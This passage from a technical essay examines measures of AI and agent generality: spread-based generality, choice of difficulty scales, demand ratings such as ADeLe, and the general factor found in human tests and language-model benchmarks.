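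The psychologist Louis Guttman studied test questions with this strict order in the 1940s. For instance, a pupil who can multiply should also be able to add, because multiplication depends on addition. But Hernández-Orallo points out that the order is rarely exact, since a pupil can multiply by zero without adding. Spread measures how far an agent is from Guttman's ideal without assuming any agent reaches it.

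The definition of spread also implies a property called compactness. If an agent loses some success on hard tasks and gains the same amount on easier ones, its capability stays the same and its generality rises. This matters when deciding how an agent should use limited resources, and it seems sensible in that setting.

By this measure, an agent can also become less general by learning something new, even if it loses no existing ability. Suppose an agent that passes every task up to difficulty 5 learns to pass all the tasks between 9 and 10. Its capability rises from 5 to 6, but its spread rises from 0 to 2.8 and its normalised generality falls from 1 to 0.67. This fits the definition, because the agent no longer passes everything up to one level of difficulty and fails everything above it. But removing the new skill to raise the score would be foolish, so generality is a poor target for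 a developer who ignores capability.

### Resting all evaluation on generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should ask how general AI models are instead of how intelligent they are. They distinguish three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI and want to keep only generality, the assumption that a system should do well on many tasks. The other two are stability, the assumption that some fixed set of tasks is the right one, and realism, the assumption that intelligence is a real property that explains success.

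Part of their evidence is that scores on intelligence-style benchmarks such as ARC-AGI do not match models' rankings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. This is a good reason not to treat an ARC-AGI score as a measure of everything. It doesn't favour generality in particular, since we would also expect two tests to disagree if the models weren't very general.

Dhar and colleagues base their main argument on the agent characteristic curve. Two models with the same average may have different curves, one failing only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. An evaluation that reports only the average can't distinguish them or predict what will happen when the mix of difficulties changes. This is correct, and the two agents with means of 0.625 illustrate the same point. But it conflicts with the paper's earlier definition of generality as a model's average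 performance across tasks.

The more serious trouble is their formula for spread. They say that it follows Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but it is a different quantity:

$$S_{\text{Dhar}}^2 = \int_0^q (h - H)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

This measures how far the agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty, $H$, rather than from the easy end. The value is therefore just as small when the successes are concentrated on hard tasks as when they are concentrated on easy ones, although Dhar and colleagues interpret a small value as success concentrated on easier tasks, followed by a clean decline.

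| Agent, on a scale from 0 to 10 | $S^2$ in the 2021 paper | $S^2$ in *On the Measure of a Model* |
|---|---|---|
| Passes everything up to 5 | 0 | 10.4 |
| Passes half the tasks at every difficulty | 25 | 41.7 |
| Passes only tasks above 5 | 50 | 10.4 |
| Perfect | 0 | 83.3 |
| Calamitous | 0 | 0 |

The agent that fails every easy task ties with the fully general one. The formula also gives more capable agents lower generality, because the successes of an agent that passes a wider range of tasks lie further from their average difficulty. Since generality is again the reciprocal of spread, the perfect agent is the least general in the table and the calamitous agent is infinitely general. An agent that passes only tasks between 9 and 10 gets an $S^2$ of 0.08 and scores as far more general than one that passes everything up to 5. Anyone applying the paper's argument should use $2M - C^2$ instead.

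Even with the right formula, generality alone is not enough to make results comparable. Two fully general agents with limits of 2 and 5 have the same spread, so an evaluation also needs to include capability. The curve also depends on the choice of tasks, although Dhar and colleagues call the resulting quantities stable under such changes. The savant with one subject out of five has a flat curve at 0.2. If a designer doubles that subject's share of the tasks at every difficulty, the curve rises to 0.4 and the capability doubles, although the agent has not changed.

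Dhar and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for testing on many tasks. With $n$ tasks and $m$ examples of each, they claim that the error in estimating a model's average performance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nm}$. But their derivation produces a sum of two errors, roughly $1/\sqrt{m} + 1/\sqrt{n}$ ignoring constants and logarithms, and they don't explain how they get from the sum to the smaller figure. With 10 tasks and 1,000 examples of each, the sum is about 0.35 and the claimed error is 0.01. The sum is more believable, because extra examples of the same 10 tasks can't show how a model would do on untested tasks. Adding a new kind of task therefore helps support a claim about generality more than adding another thousand examples of an old one.

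## Choosing a difficulty scale, and what the measure found in people, animals and machines

Anyone who ranks tasks by difficulty after seeing an agent's results can make that agent look fully general by ranking every task it failed as harder than every task it passed. The agent has then solved everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it, so its normalised generality is +1. Reversing the ranking changes the same agent's score to -1.

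The savant that passes every task in one subject and none in the other four gets a generality score of 0 if each subject has tasks at every difficulty. But if its subject is chess, and people accept that all chess problems are easier than anything in law, medicine, music or physics, the savant counts as a fully general agent of low capability. Such an argument can be made in good faith. Language models read text in chunks that often contain several letters, so a developer could reasonably say that counting the letters in a word is hard for them, though easy for a child. But if difficulty means what is hard for the agent being measured, any task it fails can be rated as hard, and gaps in its abilities no longer lower its score.

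The difficulty scale therefore has to be fixed without using the results of the agent being judged. Suppose an agent passes 10 of 20 tasks. There are 184,756 possible sets of ten tasks, and only one consists of the ten easiest. If the agent's successes had nothing to do with difficulty, it would almost never get +1 on a ranking made beforehand. A ranking made to fit its results would always give it +1, so the score would not show whether its successes were related to difficulty.

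### Where difficulty can come from

Intrinsic difficulty is a property of the task itself, such as the size of a maze or the number of things to remember. It requires no data from other agents and doesn't change when new ones appear. It can also predict performance well. *RELIC* (2025) gave language models a grammar and asked whether a string of symbols fitted it. Accuracy fell nearly to chance as the grammars and strings got longer. The same examples tended to be hard for all the models except two small ones, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, which were biased towards answering yes.

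But size can make a task harder without making it more demanding. An agent that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right about 60% of the time, so a question that combines ten additions looks hard even though each step is easy. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) call this "amalgamation" in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. Tasks of the same size may also differ in difficulty. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) asked seven models to copy a text while applying replacement rules. As the load grew, both the average quality of the work and the variation in difficulty between requests changed.

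A more ambitious intrinsic measure of difficulty is the effort of finding a solution. Leonid Levin's Kt adds the length of a program that produces the answer to the logarithm of the number of steps the program takes, then takes the smallest total over all such programs. This can in principle put very different problems on one scale, but searching for the best program takes too long for all but small problems. The result also depends on the choice of programming language, as it does with Legg and Hutter's measure.

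Extrinsic difficulty comes from the results of other agents, usually their failure rate on each task. This takes little work and needs no theory of what makes a task hard, but the scale depends on which agents are in the population. Suppose nine agents pass the same four tasks and fail a fifth, while a tenth agent passes only the fifth. The fifth task has the highest failure rate, so the tenth agent gets -1. Adding twenty copies of the tenth agent, which is easy to do with software, changes the failure rate to 30% on the fifth task and 70% on the others, so the tenth agent gets +1 and the original nine get -1.

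One remedy is to measure failure rates once, in a fixed group such as adult humans, and use them as the task difficulties for every later agent. The copies then have no effect. However, the scale depends on what that group finds hard. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers but easily recognise a face, so a scale based on people measures generality by human standards.

Item response theory estimates the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from the response matrix. In its simplest form, the probability that agent $i$ passes task $j$ is

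$$P_{i,j} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the agent's ability and $b_j$ is the task's difficulty. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities, so the scale has no natural zero. Capability, by contrast, is an area measured from zero, and an evaluator who uses these difficulties has to choose the starting point.

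The estimates also depend on which agents and tasks were in the data, and the basic method can't assign a difficulty to a task that no agent has attempted. More seriously for a measure of generality, the formula assumes that every agent's success falls smoothly as difficulty rises. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that it is circular to study general intelligence with a method that assumes this.

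### Stretching the scale

People who agree on which tasks are harder may still disagree about how much harder they are. Suppose agent X passes every task between difficulty 1 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, while agent Y passes every task up to 4 and every task between 9 and 10. The table shows their normalised generality on this scale and on two others that keep the tasks in the same order. One replaces each difficulty $h$ with $h^2/10$, which squeezes the easy end, and the other with $\sqrt{10h}$, which stretches the easy end.

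| Scale | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Easy end squeezed | 0.97 | -0.09 |
| Easy end stretched | -0.17 | 0.85 |

The agents tie on the original scale, but either can be far ahead on another. Compressing the easy end shrinks the part of the scale that holds agent X's failures on the easiest tasks, so they barely affect its score. Stretching the easy end does the same for agent Y's odd successes on the hardest tasks. Only an agent that passes everything up to a limit and nothing beyond it keeps its score of +1 on all three scales.

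Using only the tasks' order of difficulty avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how many tasks the designer includes at each level. Often no fact settles whether a maze with twice as many steps is twice as hard, so anyone who reports a figure well below +1 should also calculate it with another reasonable spacing between difficulty levels.

### The 2021 experiments

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures to several sets of results, including five for which they had an intrinsic difficulty.

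| Test | Subjects | Source of difficulty | Normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elithorn's mazes | 496 people | Structure of the maze | 0.31 on average | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people | Levin's Kt | 0.45 on average | 0.36 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, six neural networks | Distortion of the image | Highest in people | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | Number of odours | Near 0 for most | – |
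| Iris flowers | 419 classifiers | Neighbours of other species | 0.75 on average | Negative |

In Elithorn's maze test, the player looks for the route through a lattice that collects the most dots. Each person got 23 mazes. Their mean generality was 0.31, which implies that, for a typical person, a randomly chosen failure was on a harder maze than a randomly chosen success about two times in three. Generality was below zero for 66 people (13.31%). Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call these people "abstruse" and suggest that they may have used specialised strategies, such as staying near the middle of the maze.

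Luck could explain most of these cases. With only 23 results, a person whose true figure is 0.31 would score below zero roughly one time in ten. The same noise makes the correlation of 0.03 weaker evidence, because random error in each person's measured generality would hide much of any real relationship with capability.

**Letter series.** In each of 35 problems, the subjects had to continue a sequence of letters or fill in a missing one. Among the 48 people, the more capable tended to be more general, but with so few people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6.

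Of the 12 computer programs tested, two looked for arithmetic progressions. Their capabilities were between 11 and 12, which was very good, but they were less general than most of the people because they solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for and failed simple series that followed another pattern. Other programs always answered with the same letter. Most of these had low generality, but the one that always answered "a" did better because a few of the easy series happened to have that answer. With so few problems, chance matches like these can raise a program's measured generality even if the difficulty scale is sound.

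In the object recognition test, subjects saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. The data covered 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distrust the correlation of 0.92 between capability and generality. The test covered only a small range of difficulties, so a capable subject's curve had to drop steeply near the end of the scale, which by itself produces high generality. The correlation also rests on just eight points, because the people count as one subject and the macaques as another. An average over 1,472 people doesn't show how general any one of them is.

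Lucky guesses may also have contributed, if the scores include them. With two options, an agent that recognises every picture up to its limit still gets half of the harder ones right. On a scale from 0 to 10, such agents with limits of 2, 5 and 8 would have normalised generalities of 0.33, 0.67 and 0.89. The more capable agents would seem more general, although each has a clean cut-off.

**Odour memory.** The rats had to choose a new smell over one they had met before, with up to 72 smells in a session. Most rats did about equally well however many smells they had to remember. Researchers often score this test by counting correct choices before the first mistake, which assumes that a rat remembers perfectly up to some number and then fails. The rats' steady performance suggests that no such limit exists.

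Nearly every rat may have a figure near zero because the number of smells is a poor measure of difficulty for rats, not because rats are specialists. The measure always tests the agent and the scale together, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat the average over a population as a sign of how well the scale explains its behaviour. If some agents have high generality on a scale and others don't, as with the letter series, the difference probably lies in the agents, but if nearly all have low generality, the scale is the first thing to question.

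The iris dataset contains measurements of 150 flowers from three species, and a classifier guesses each flower's species from its measurements. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues first measured a flower's difficulty by how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the data belonged to another species. On that scale, the most capable classifier was a neural network and the most general was a kind of decision tree. They then measured difficulty by how many yes/no questions a decision tree needed to identify the flower. On this scale, a linear discriminant, which separates species with straight boundaries, was the most capable, and a support vector machine was the most general. The classifiers and their answers were the same in both cases, so both rankings depended on the choice of scale.

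Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that capability and generality can vary separately. The arithmetic programs show this for individual agents, because one clear case is enough. The evidence about populations is weaker. The correlations between the two range from negative to 0.92, but noise, a narrow range of difficulties and the choice of scale could account for much of this variation. Their suggestion that people are more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time is also tentative, because the machines scored as more general than people in another of their examples.

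### Rating tasks by what they demand

A newer approach is to rate each task by the abilities and knowledge it requires. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 sets of instructions for rating these demands, which include logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each demand gets a level from 0 (none) to 5 or above. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The rated questions form a test battery called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels".

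Each level is supposed to mean the same thing on every scale. A question's level is the lowest $l$ for which at least 95% of samples of $10^l$ people include someone who answers it correctly. Zhou and colleagues write "highest", but they must mean "lowest", since a larger sample only makes a correct answer more likely. On that reading, between about 3% and 26% of people could answer a question at level 2, and between 0.3% and 3% one at level 3. These percentages guided the wording of the instructions, but nobody measured them, and Zhou and colleagues leave a proper calibration to future work.

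This method answers the reordering objection because the rater rates the question, not how the judged model did on it. It also works for new tasks. The researchers trained programs to predict a model's successes from the ratings, then tested them on benchmarks left out of the training. The programs ranked a random success above a random failure about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For questions like those in the training data, the figure was 84%. GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models judged, but ratings from DeepSeek-V3 predicted success about as well.

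For each model and each scale, Zhou and colleagues plot success against demand and take the area under the curve, just as for capability. The profile therefore contains 18 capabilities but no equivalent of spread. They fit a smooth S-shaped curve and force it towards zero by adding an artificial failure at level 20 that carries half the total weight. A curve of this shape can only fall as demand rises, so a model that failed easy questions and passed harder ones would not stand out.

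*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) used similar ratings to compare six AI systems from Google and OpenAI. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash each rated the questions for 18 capabilities. For two of these capabilities, one concerning attention and the other remembering to do things later, the two models' rankings of the questions were almost unrelated, so the researchers dropped both. They merged the remaining 16 into eight dimensions because questions that demanded one capability often demanded others too.

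All six systems were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in planning actions and reasoning about objects. Their average capability was 5.59 for factual knowledge and 0.29 for keeping track of objects. The scale is logarithmic, so this difference is a ratio of about 200 to 1. Yet they answered 59.0% of the questions that required factual knowledge and 45.8% of those that required keeping track of objects.

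So most of the apparent unevenness comes from the statistical model, which has to estimate which of several demands caused each failure. Factual knowledge was part of 99% of the questions, and no question reached level 5 on any dimension, so a capability of 5.59 is an extrapolation beyond the hardest question. Prunty and colleagues also don't assume that level 4 on one dimension is as demanding as level 4 on another. It is therefore safer to compare two systems on the same dimension than to compare one system's memory with its planning. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning actions, and the next best system scored 2.37. But a claim about evenness requires comparing one system's scores across dimensions.

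This model also lacks a fixed zero, because it adds a constant to its estimate for every question, and raising all of an agent's capabilities has the same effect as raising that constant. In a simulation with 20 agents, the researchers first let each agent have its own constant. The estimates recovered the shape of the agents' profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated values, but hardly recovered their overall levels, with a correlation of 0.12. When all the agents shared one constant, the correlation for overall levels rose to 0.98. Researchers can therefore estimate an agent's relative strengths from its own results, but its overall level is meaningful only in comparison with other agents. The researchers generated the simulated data with the same formula they used for the estimates, so the simulation doesn't show that real systems follow it.

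### Language models that fail easy tasks

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) based its difficulty scale on volunteers' estimates of how likely a person was to fail tasks in five areas: addition, anagrams, geography, science and reworking a given text. The researchers used these estimates to choose a simple measure of difficulty for most areas, such as the number of carries in a sum, and put every area on a scale from 0 to 100. They then tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including GPT-4.

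Success fell as difficulty rose, so human expectations were a useful guide. But models that could solve very hard tasks still made mistakes on easy ones. A model might add 50-digit numbers correctly but get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium and high difficulty. It was almost perfect on the easier science questions, but this was the only safe region the study found. "Easy" is relative in the geography test, where all three of the paper's sample questions have difficulties above 90. The anagrams are a fairer test because they include ones as simple as "efe".

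Like the agent that learned only the hardest tasks, a model that progresses like this becomes more capable but less general. Suppose it passes 90% of the tasks in the easy half of the scale and 10% in the hard half, while its successor still passes 90% of the easy ones but 60% of the hard ones. If difficulty runs from 0 to 10, capability rises from 5 to 7.5 and normalised generality falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A user can then predict the model's failures less well from the difficulty of the task.

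These models are now outdated, and the evidence on newer ones is patchy. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved a larger share of medium problems than easy ones in three languages. It solved 4.5% of the easy problems and 35.7% of the medium ones in Swahili, 22.9% and 41.9% in Telugu, and 47.5% and 50.9% in Bengali. The model mostly kept to the language of the question on easy problems but almost never did on medium ones. The paper suggests that switching to a language it handled better helped it solve more. If so, the model was capable of solving more of the easy problems than it did.

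Larger models seem more consistent, at least when the wording changes. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score for reliability across variations of a prompt. On word-count instructions, GPT-5 dropped from 96.0% to 88.0%, while the smaller Qwen3-32B dropped from 83.1% to 40.0%. This test measures consistency and doesn't compare easy tasks with hard ones. Neither study repeats the 2024 design on a current leading model, so the best models may have closed the gap on easy tasks.

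*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam, separately from solving them. The models could identify the hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings barely matched their own success. Adding a red herring to a problem lowered the chance of a correct answer by 12.6 percentage points on average, with the largest drop on problems the models had rated as easy. A model's own difficulty ratings are therefore a poor basis for the scale, even though models can follow detailed written instructions for rating a task's demands fairly well.

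## Looking for generality in a population of agents

Researchers can study a group of agents together without a difficulty scale. They measure how closely the columns of the response matrix agree, instead of comparing the scores within a row.

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. For tasks $a$ and $b$ and a population of $M$ agents, it is

$$r_{a,b} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{(R_{i,a}-\bar{R}_a)(R_{i,b}-\bar{R}_b)}{s_a\,s_b}$$

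where $\bar{R}_a$ is the population's mean score on task $a$ and $s_a$ is the standard deviation of those scores. The correlation is positive if agents that are above average on one task tend to be above average on the other, and negative if they tend to be below. It runs from -1 to +1. The average over all pairs of tasks is a rough measure of how much the tasks have in common for that population.

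In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on some mental tests usually did well on the rest. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have found it repeatedly in different populations. The main exceptions, according to Hernández-Orallo, are tests tied to a particular culture or education, such as Korean vocabulary or chess.

Spearman explained the pattern with a single hidden quantity, the general factor or $g$. In his model, an agent's standardised score on a task is

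$$z_{i,j} = \lambda_j\,g_i + e_{i,j}$$

where $g_i$ is the agent's position on the factor, $\lambda_j$ is the task's loading (how strongly the factor affects it), and $e_{i,j}$ is everything specific to that agent on that task. The correlation between two tasks is then the product of their loadings, so tasks with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 have a correlation of 0.4.

Researchers measure the factor's strength by the share of variation in scores it accounts for. A simple version uses the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. If every pair of $N$ tasks has the same positive correlation $r$, its share is $(1+(N-1)r)/N$. Even five uncorrelated tasks give a share of 20%, so a low share is weak evidence of a common factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share in people at 40–60%. Other studies report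 a share of the common variance, which excludes variation specific to a single task, so their percentages are not comparable with shares of the total variance.

The factor is a statistical summary and may not correspond to any single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests would correlate even without a general ability if they drew on overlapping samples of many small, unrelated abilities. If each test used a random half of these abilities, any two tests would share about half of the abilities they used, and their correlation would be about 0.5. Others have suggested that abilities help one another develop, which would also produce positive correlations.

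### Why a strong factor doesn't make any agent general

Five savants, each of which passes a different one of five tasks, are about as far from general as a population can be. The correlation between any two tasks is -0.25, which is the lowest average that five tasks can have. Now add one perfect agent and one calamitous agent. Two agents in seven pass any given task, and one in seven (the perfect agent) passes both tasks in any given pair, so the correlation becomes

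$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{7}-\left(\frac{2}{7}\right)^2}{\frac{2}{7}\times\frac{5}{7}} = 0.30$$

The first principal component now accounts for 44% of the variation, which is within the usual range for people, even though five of the seven agents are still savants. Most of the change comes from the perfect agent, which alone would raise the correlation to 0.25.

| Population, on five tasks | Mean correlation |
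|---|---|
| Five savants, each on a different task | -0.25 |
| The same five plus a perfect and a calamitous agent | 0.30 |
| Six agents that pass only the easiest 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 tasks | 0.49 |
| The five example agents | 0.69 |

None of the six agents in the third row fails a task that is easier than one it passes. But their mean correlation is lower than that of the five example agents, which include the gapped agent and a savant. Pass/fail results on a very easy task and a very hard one can't correlate strongly, because many agents pass the easy one and fail the hard one.

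Correlations between tasks can even be negative when every agent performs almost equally well on every task. If one agent scores 0.81 and 0.79 on two tasks, and another scores 0.79 and 0.81, the correlation is -1. A correlation depends on how agents differ from one another, so when they are all at about the same level, tiny differences determine it.

For the same reason, a population made up entirely of perfect agents, or entirely of calamitous ones, has no correlations, while a population with one of each has a correlation of +1 between every pair of tasks. Neither result measures the generality of a single agent, so this approach avoids the paradox but doesn't address the question most people wanted answered.

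The analysis does give each agent a $g$ score, which estimates its position on the factor. But this score is essentially a weighted average of the agent's task scores, so the even and gapped agents get similar $g$ scores if the five tasks have equal loadings.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Spearman's other finding is much more disputed. When he divided people by ability, the mean correlation between tests was 0.78 in the low-ability group and 0.47 in the normal-ability group. The general factor seemed to matter less among more able people, which is odd if the factor is general intelligence.

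He compared this with diminishing returns in economics, where adding more of one ingredient eventually stops helping because something else is in short supply. A person who already has plenty of general ability would gain less from more of it. He also suggested that hard problems require a combination of special skills, whereas people of low ability can rely only on their general resources. In 1989 Detterman and Daniel proposed that a deficit in some central mental process holds everything else down to the same level, while people without such a deficit can be good at some things and bad at others. Deary and colleagues suggested in 1996 that genes contribute more at low levels of ability.

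These explanations may be unnecessary, because the law may result from ordinary tests being too easy for able people, who may solve most of the problems mechanically, without using their general intelligence. Fogarty and Stankov tried to correct for this in 1995 by giving harder problems to the abler group and easier ones to the other. The abler group then had the higher correlations, contrary to the law. Such corrections are tricky, however, because hard problems are often specialised. For example, a number series based on the Fibonacci sequence mainly tests whether somebody has heard of it.

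Arthur Jensen raised the most damaging objection, that the abler groups usually varied less in ability to begin with. Suppose each score is the sum of general ability and something specific to the test, and the specific part varies equally in both groups. The correlation is then $V_g/(V_g+V_e)$, where $V_g$ is the variance of general ability and $V_e$ is the variance of the specific part. For a correlation of 0.78, $V_g$ must be 3.55 times $V_e$, and for 0.47 it must be 0.89 times. So if general ability had four times the variance, or twice the standard deviation, in the low-ability group, Spearman's two figures would follow without any difference in how the groups' minds were organised.

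Other researchers have replicated the finding many times, but Jensen's objection still applies to any replication with the same imbalance between groups. Murray and colleagues argued in 2013 that the law could be a statistical artefact. Hernández-Orallo reviewed the debate in 2019 and thought it was still unclear whether the law holds for humans, or only for certain populations and tests.

### Testing the law on video-game programs

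Artificial agents seem like a good way around some of these problems, since a researcher can choose the tasks more freely and sometimes the agents too. Hernández-Orallo ran two experiments with artificial agents in his 2019 paper.

The first used the 23 programs from the 2015 video-game competition. Each program played five levels of each of 49 games, five times per level, for 28,175 trials in all. Each level counted as a task, giving 245 tasks and 29,890 pairs of tasks. The mean correlation between tasks was only 0.106, and about 58% of the correlations were positive. A single factor explained 22% of the variance. Hernández-Orallo concluded that the best entrants were not really general-purpose game players.

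The levels that no agent beat probably lowered the average correlation. Agents' scores on these levels differed only by added noise, so their correlations with scores on other levels would tend to average zero.

To look for Spearman's law, he sorted the programs by average performance and calculated the mean correlation within overlapping groups of 20, starting with the weakest 20, then the 20 starting from the second-weakest, and so on. He repeated this with groups of 17, 14, 11, 8 and 5. The correlations didn't clearly rise or fall with ability. They mostly followed the variance of the programs' average performance in each group, as expected from Jensen's objection.

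He then tried to match the tasks to the programs, as Fogarty and Stankov had done with people, so that weak programs faced easy levels and strong programs hard ones. The game designers had numbered the levels of each game, but the numbers had a correlation of -0.03 with average performance, so they were useless for measuring difficulty. He instead calculated a level's difficulty as the share of attempts that failed.

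With this measure, the mean correlation rose slightly among the abler programs. The five best programs on the 53 hardest tasks had a mean correlation of about 0.13, which was high for such a small group. But the rise was statistically significant for only two of the six group sizes, and for two of the others the trend was slightly downwards. Even the significant results are doubtful, because any two neighbouring groups of 20 have 19 programs in common, and a straight line fitted to four such groups looks more certain than it is. The variance of performance also rose with ability at every group size, so Jensen's objection applies here too, but in the opposite direction.

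### Random programs in tiny worlds

The second experiment removed human designers almost entirely. Each task was a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1 and change step by step according to a fixed rule. The rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pattern, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. Hernández-Orallo used all of them, with 21 cells joined in a ring.

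An agent sits on one of the cells. At each step it sees the two neighbouring cells, may move left or right, and may change the cell it is on. Its reward increases with the number of 1s around it, and nearby cells count for more. Some rules undo everything an agent writes, while others fill the row with 1s whatever it does. The agents were 400 short programs, each a random string of up to 20 instructions.

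About 91% of the pairs of tasks had a positive correlation, and the mean correlation was 0.125, although one might expect random programs to show no positive manifold. For some group sizes, the correlations also fell slightly as ability rose, which looks like a weak form of Spearman's law. However, the variance of performance in each group was practically the same as the mean correlation, so again the law was not needed to explain the fall.

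The correlations were positive because all 256 tasks in the battery rewarded the same thing, being surrounded by 1s. A program that keeps writing 1s does well under most rules, and one that keeps writing 0s does badly, though neither reacts to the rule it is in.

He therefore mirrored the reward in half of the tasks, so that agents had to surround themselves with 0s instead. Always writing 1s now helps in one half and hurts in the other. If the programs couldn't tell which kind of task they were in, this change would have made them all equally good on average, much as in the no-free-lunch theorems. So he also let each program see whether its last reward had been above 0.25. A program could then, in principle, try something and keep doing it only if the reward was above that threshold.

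With 256 new programs, the mean correlation fell to 0.004. A single factor explained only 1% of the variance, compared with 16% before the change, so there was hardly any common factor. The mean alone could not show this, because positive correlations between tasks of the same kind could cancel out negative ones between tasks of opposite kinds.

The programs in the first version were no more general than those in the second, so a positive manifold in a set of benchmarks does not by itself show that the models are general. If a habit such as writing long and confident answers raises scores on every test in a battery, models that have the habit will do better across the battery and a general factor will appear.

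Finally, he matched tasks to programs by difficulty. He defined a task's difficulty as the length of the shortest program that does acceptably well on it, and estimated this by trying 400 random programs per task and counting the best tenth as acceptable. The correlations now rose with ability. The slope was significant, and the variances didn't explain it, but the correlations were never much more than 0.01.

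Neither experiment showed any sign of Spearman's law. Hernández-Orallo tentatively proposed the reverse, a "universal law of augmenting returns", under which the positive manifold is stronger in more able populations if the tasks suit their level. His reason was mainly conceptual. Human test designers can't easily write questions that are too hard for any human, so human scores hit a ceiling, but tasks for machines have no such limit.

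He acknowledged that the data gave this little support, since the population of game programs was very small and two scenarios are not enough to generalise from. He also acknowledged that with agents this weak there may be nothing yet to saturate. I would put that more strongly, because a correlation of 0.004 can hardly diminish. The experiments are good evidence that a positive manifold isn't inevitable, but we can't infer much from them about how one changes as agents improve.

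### The general factor in language models

Language models are a better test in one respect, because their positive manifold is very strong. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on twelve tests and found that a general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with the 40–50% they report for people. They thought the narrow range of tests might have inflated the figure, and they declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence" because that would require spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

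Later studies have found even stronger factors. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026, which had 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting for how much reasoning it does, so some entries are near-copies of others. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. The research organisation Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, which isn't much lower than the 0.79 it finds within categories.

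Researchers disagree more about whether there are factors beyond a general one. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in 29 models, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu's data supported one. Some of this variation comes from the choice of benchmarks, and some from the statistical rule for deciding when a factor is big enough to keep.

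The extra factors are usually small. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) fits a single factor but finds links between particular tests that the factor doesn't explain, such as one between a mathematics test and a general-knowledge test that includes mathematics questions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a borderline second component that separates skill at agentic tasks from skill at vision and mathematics, and names it after Anthropic's Claude models.

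Krakauer claims more than this. He removed the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with a mean of -0.24, which he interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But removing a component on which five tests load about equally forces the remaining correlations to average about -0.25, for the same reason that five savants have that correlation. The average is therefore no evidence of specialisation. The individual correlations are more interesting, since two hard tests of mathematics and science were still positively correlated (+0.59) while the science test and a test of school arithmetic were negatively correlated (-0.80), but 19 models is a small sample.

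### Release dates, model size and training data

A population that includes both old and new models is much like the savants with a perfect and a calamitous agent added. The old models do badly on nearly everything and the new ones do well, so all the benchmarks correlate. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, benchmarks that span many years have higher correlations for this reason, even where current models differ.

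Researchers can correct for this by predicting each benchmark score from the model's release date and analysing only the prediction errors. When Krakauer did so, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the models' positions on the factor. Adjusting for it lowered the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from -5.3 to 32.7 points, so the true drop could be zero or more than twice the estimate. As Zhu points out, the variation associated with release date also includes real progress.

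Model size explains some of the factor too. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 reasoning and language tasks from a leaderboard of open models. Controlling for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, reduced the mean correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounted for about a quarter of the correlation.

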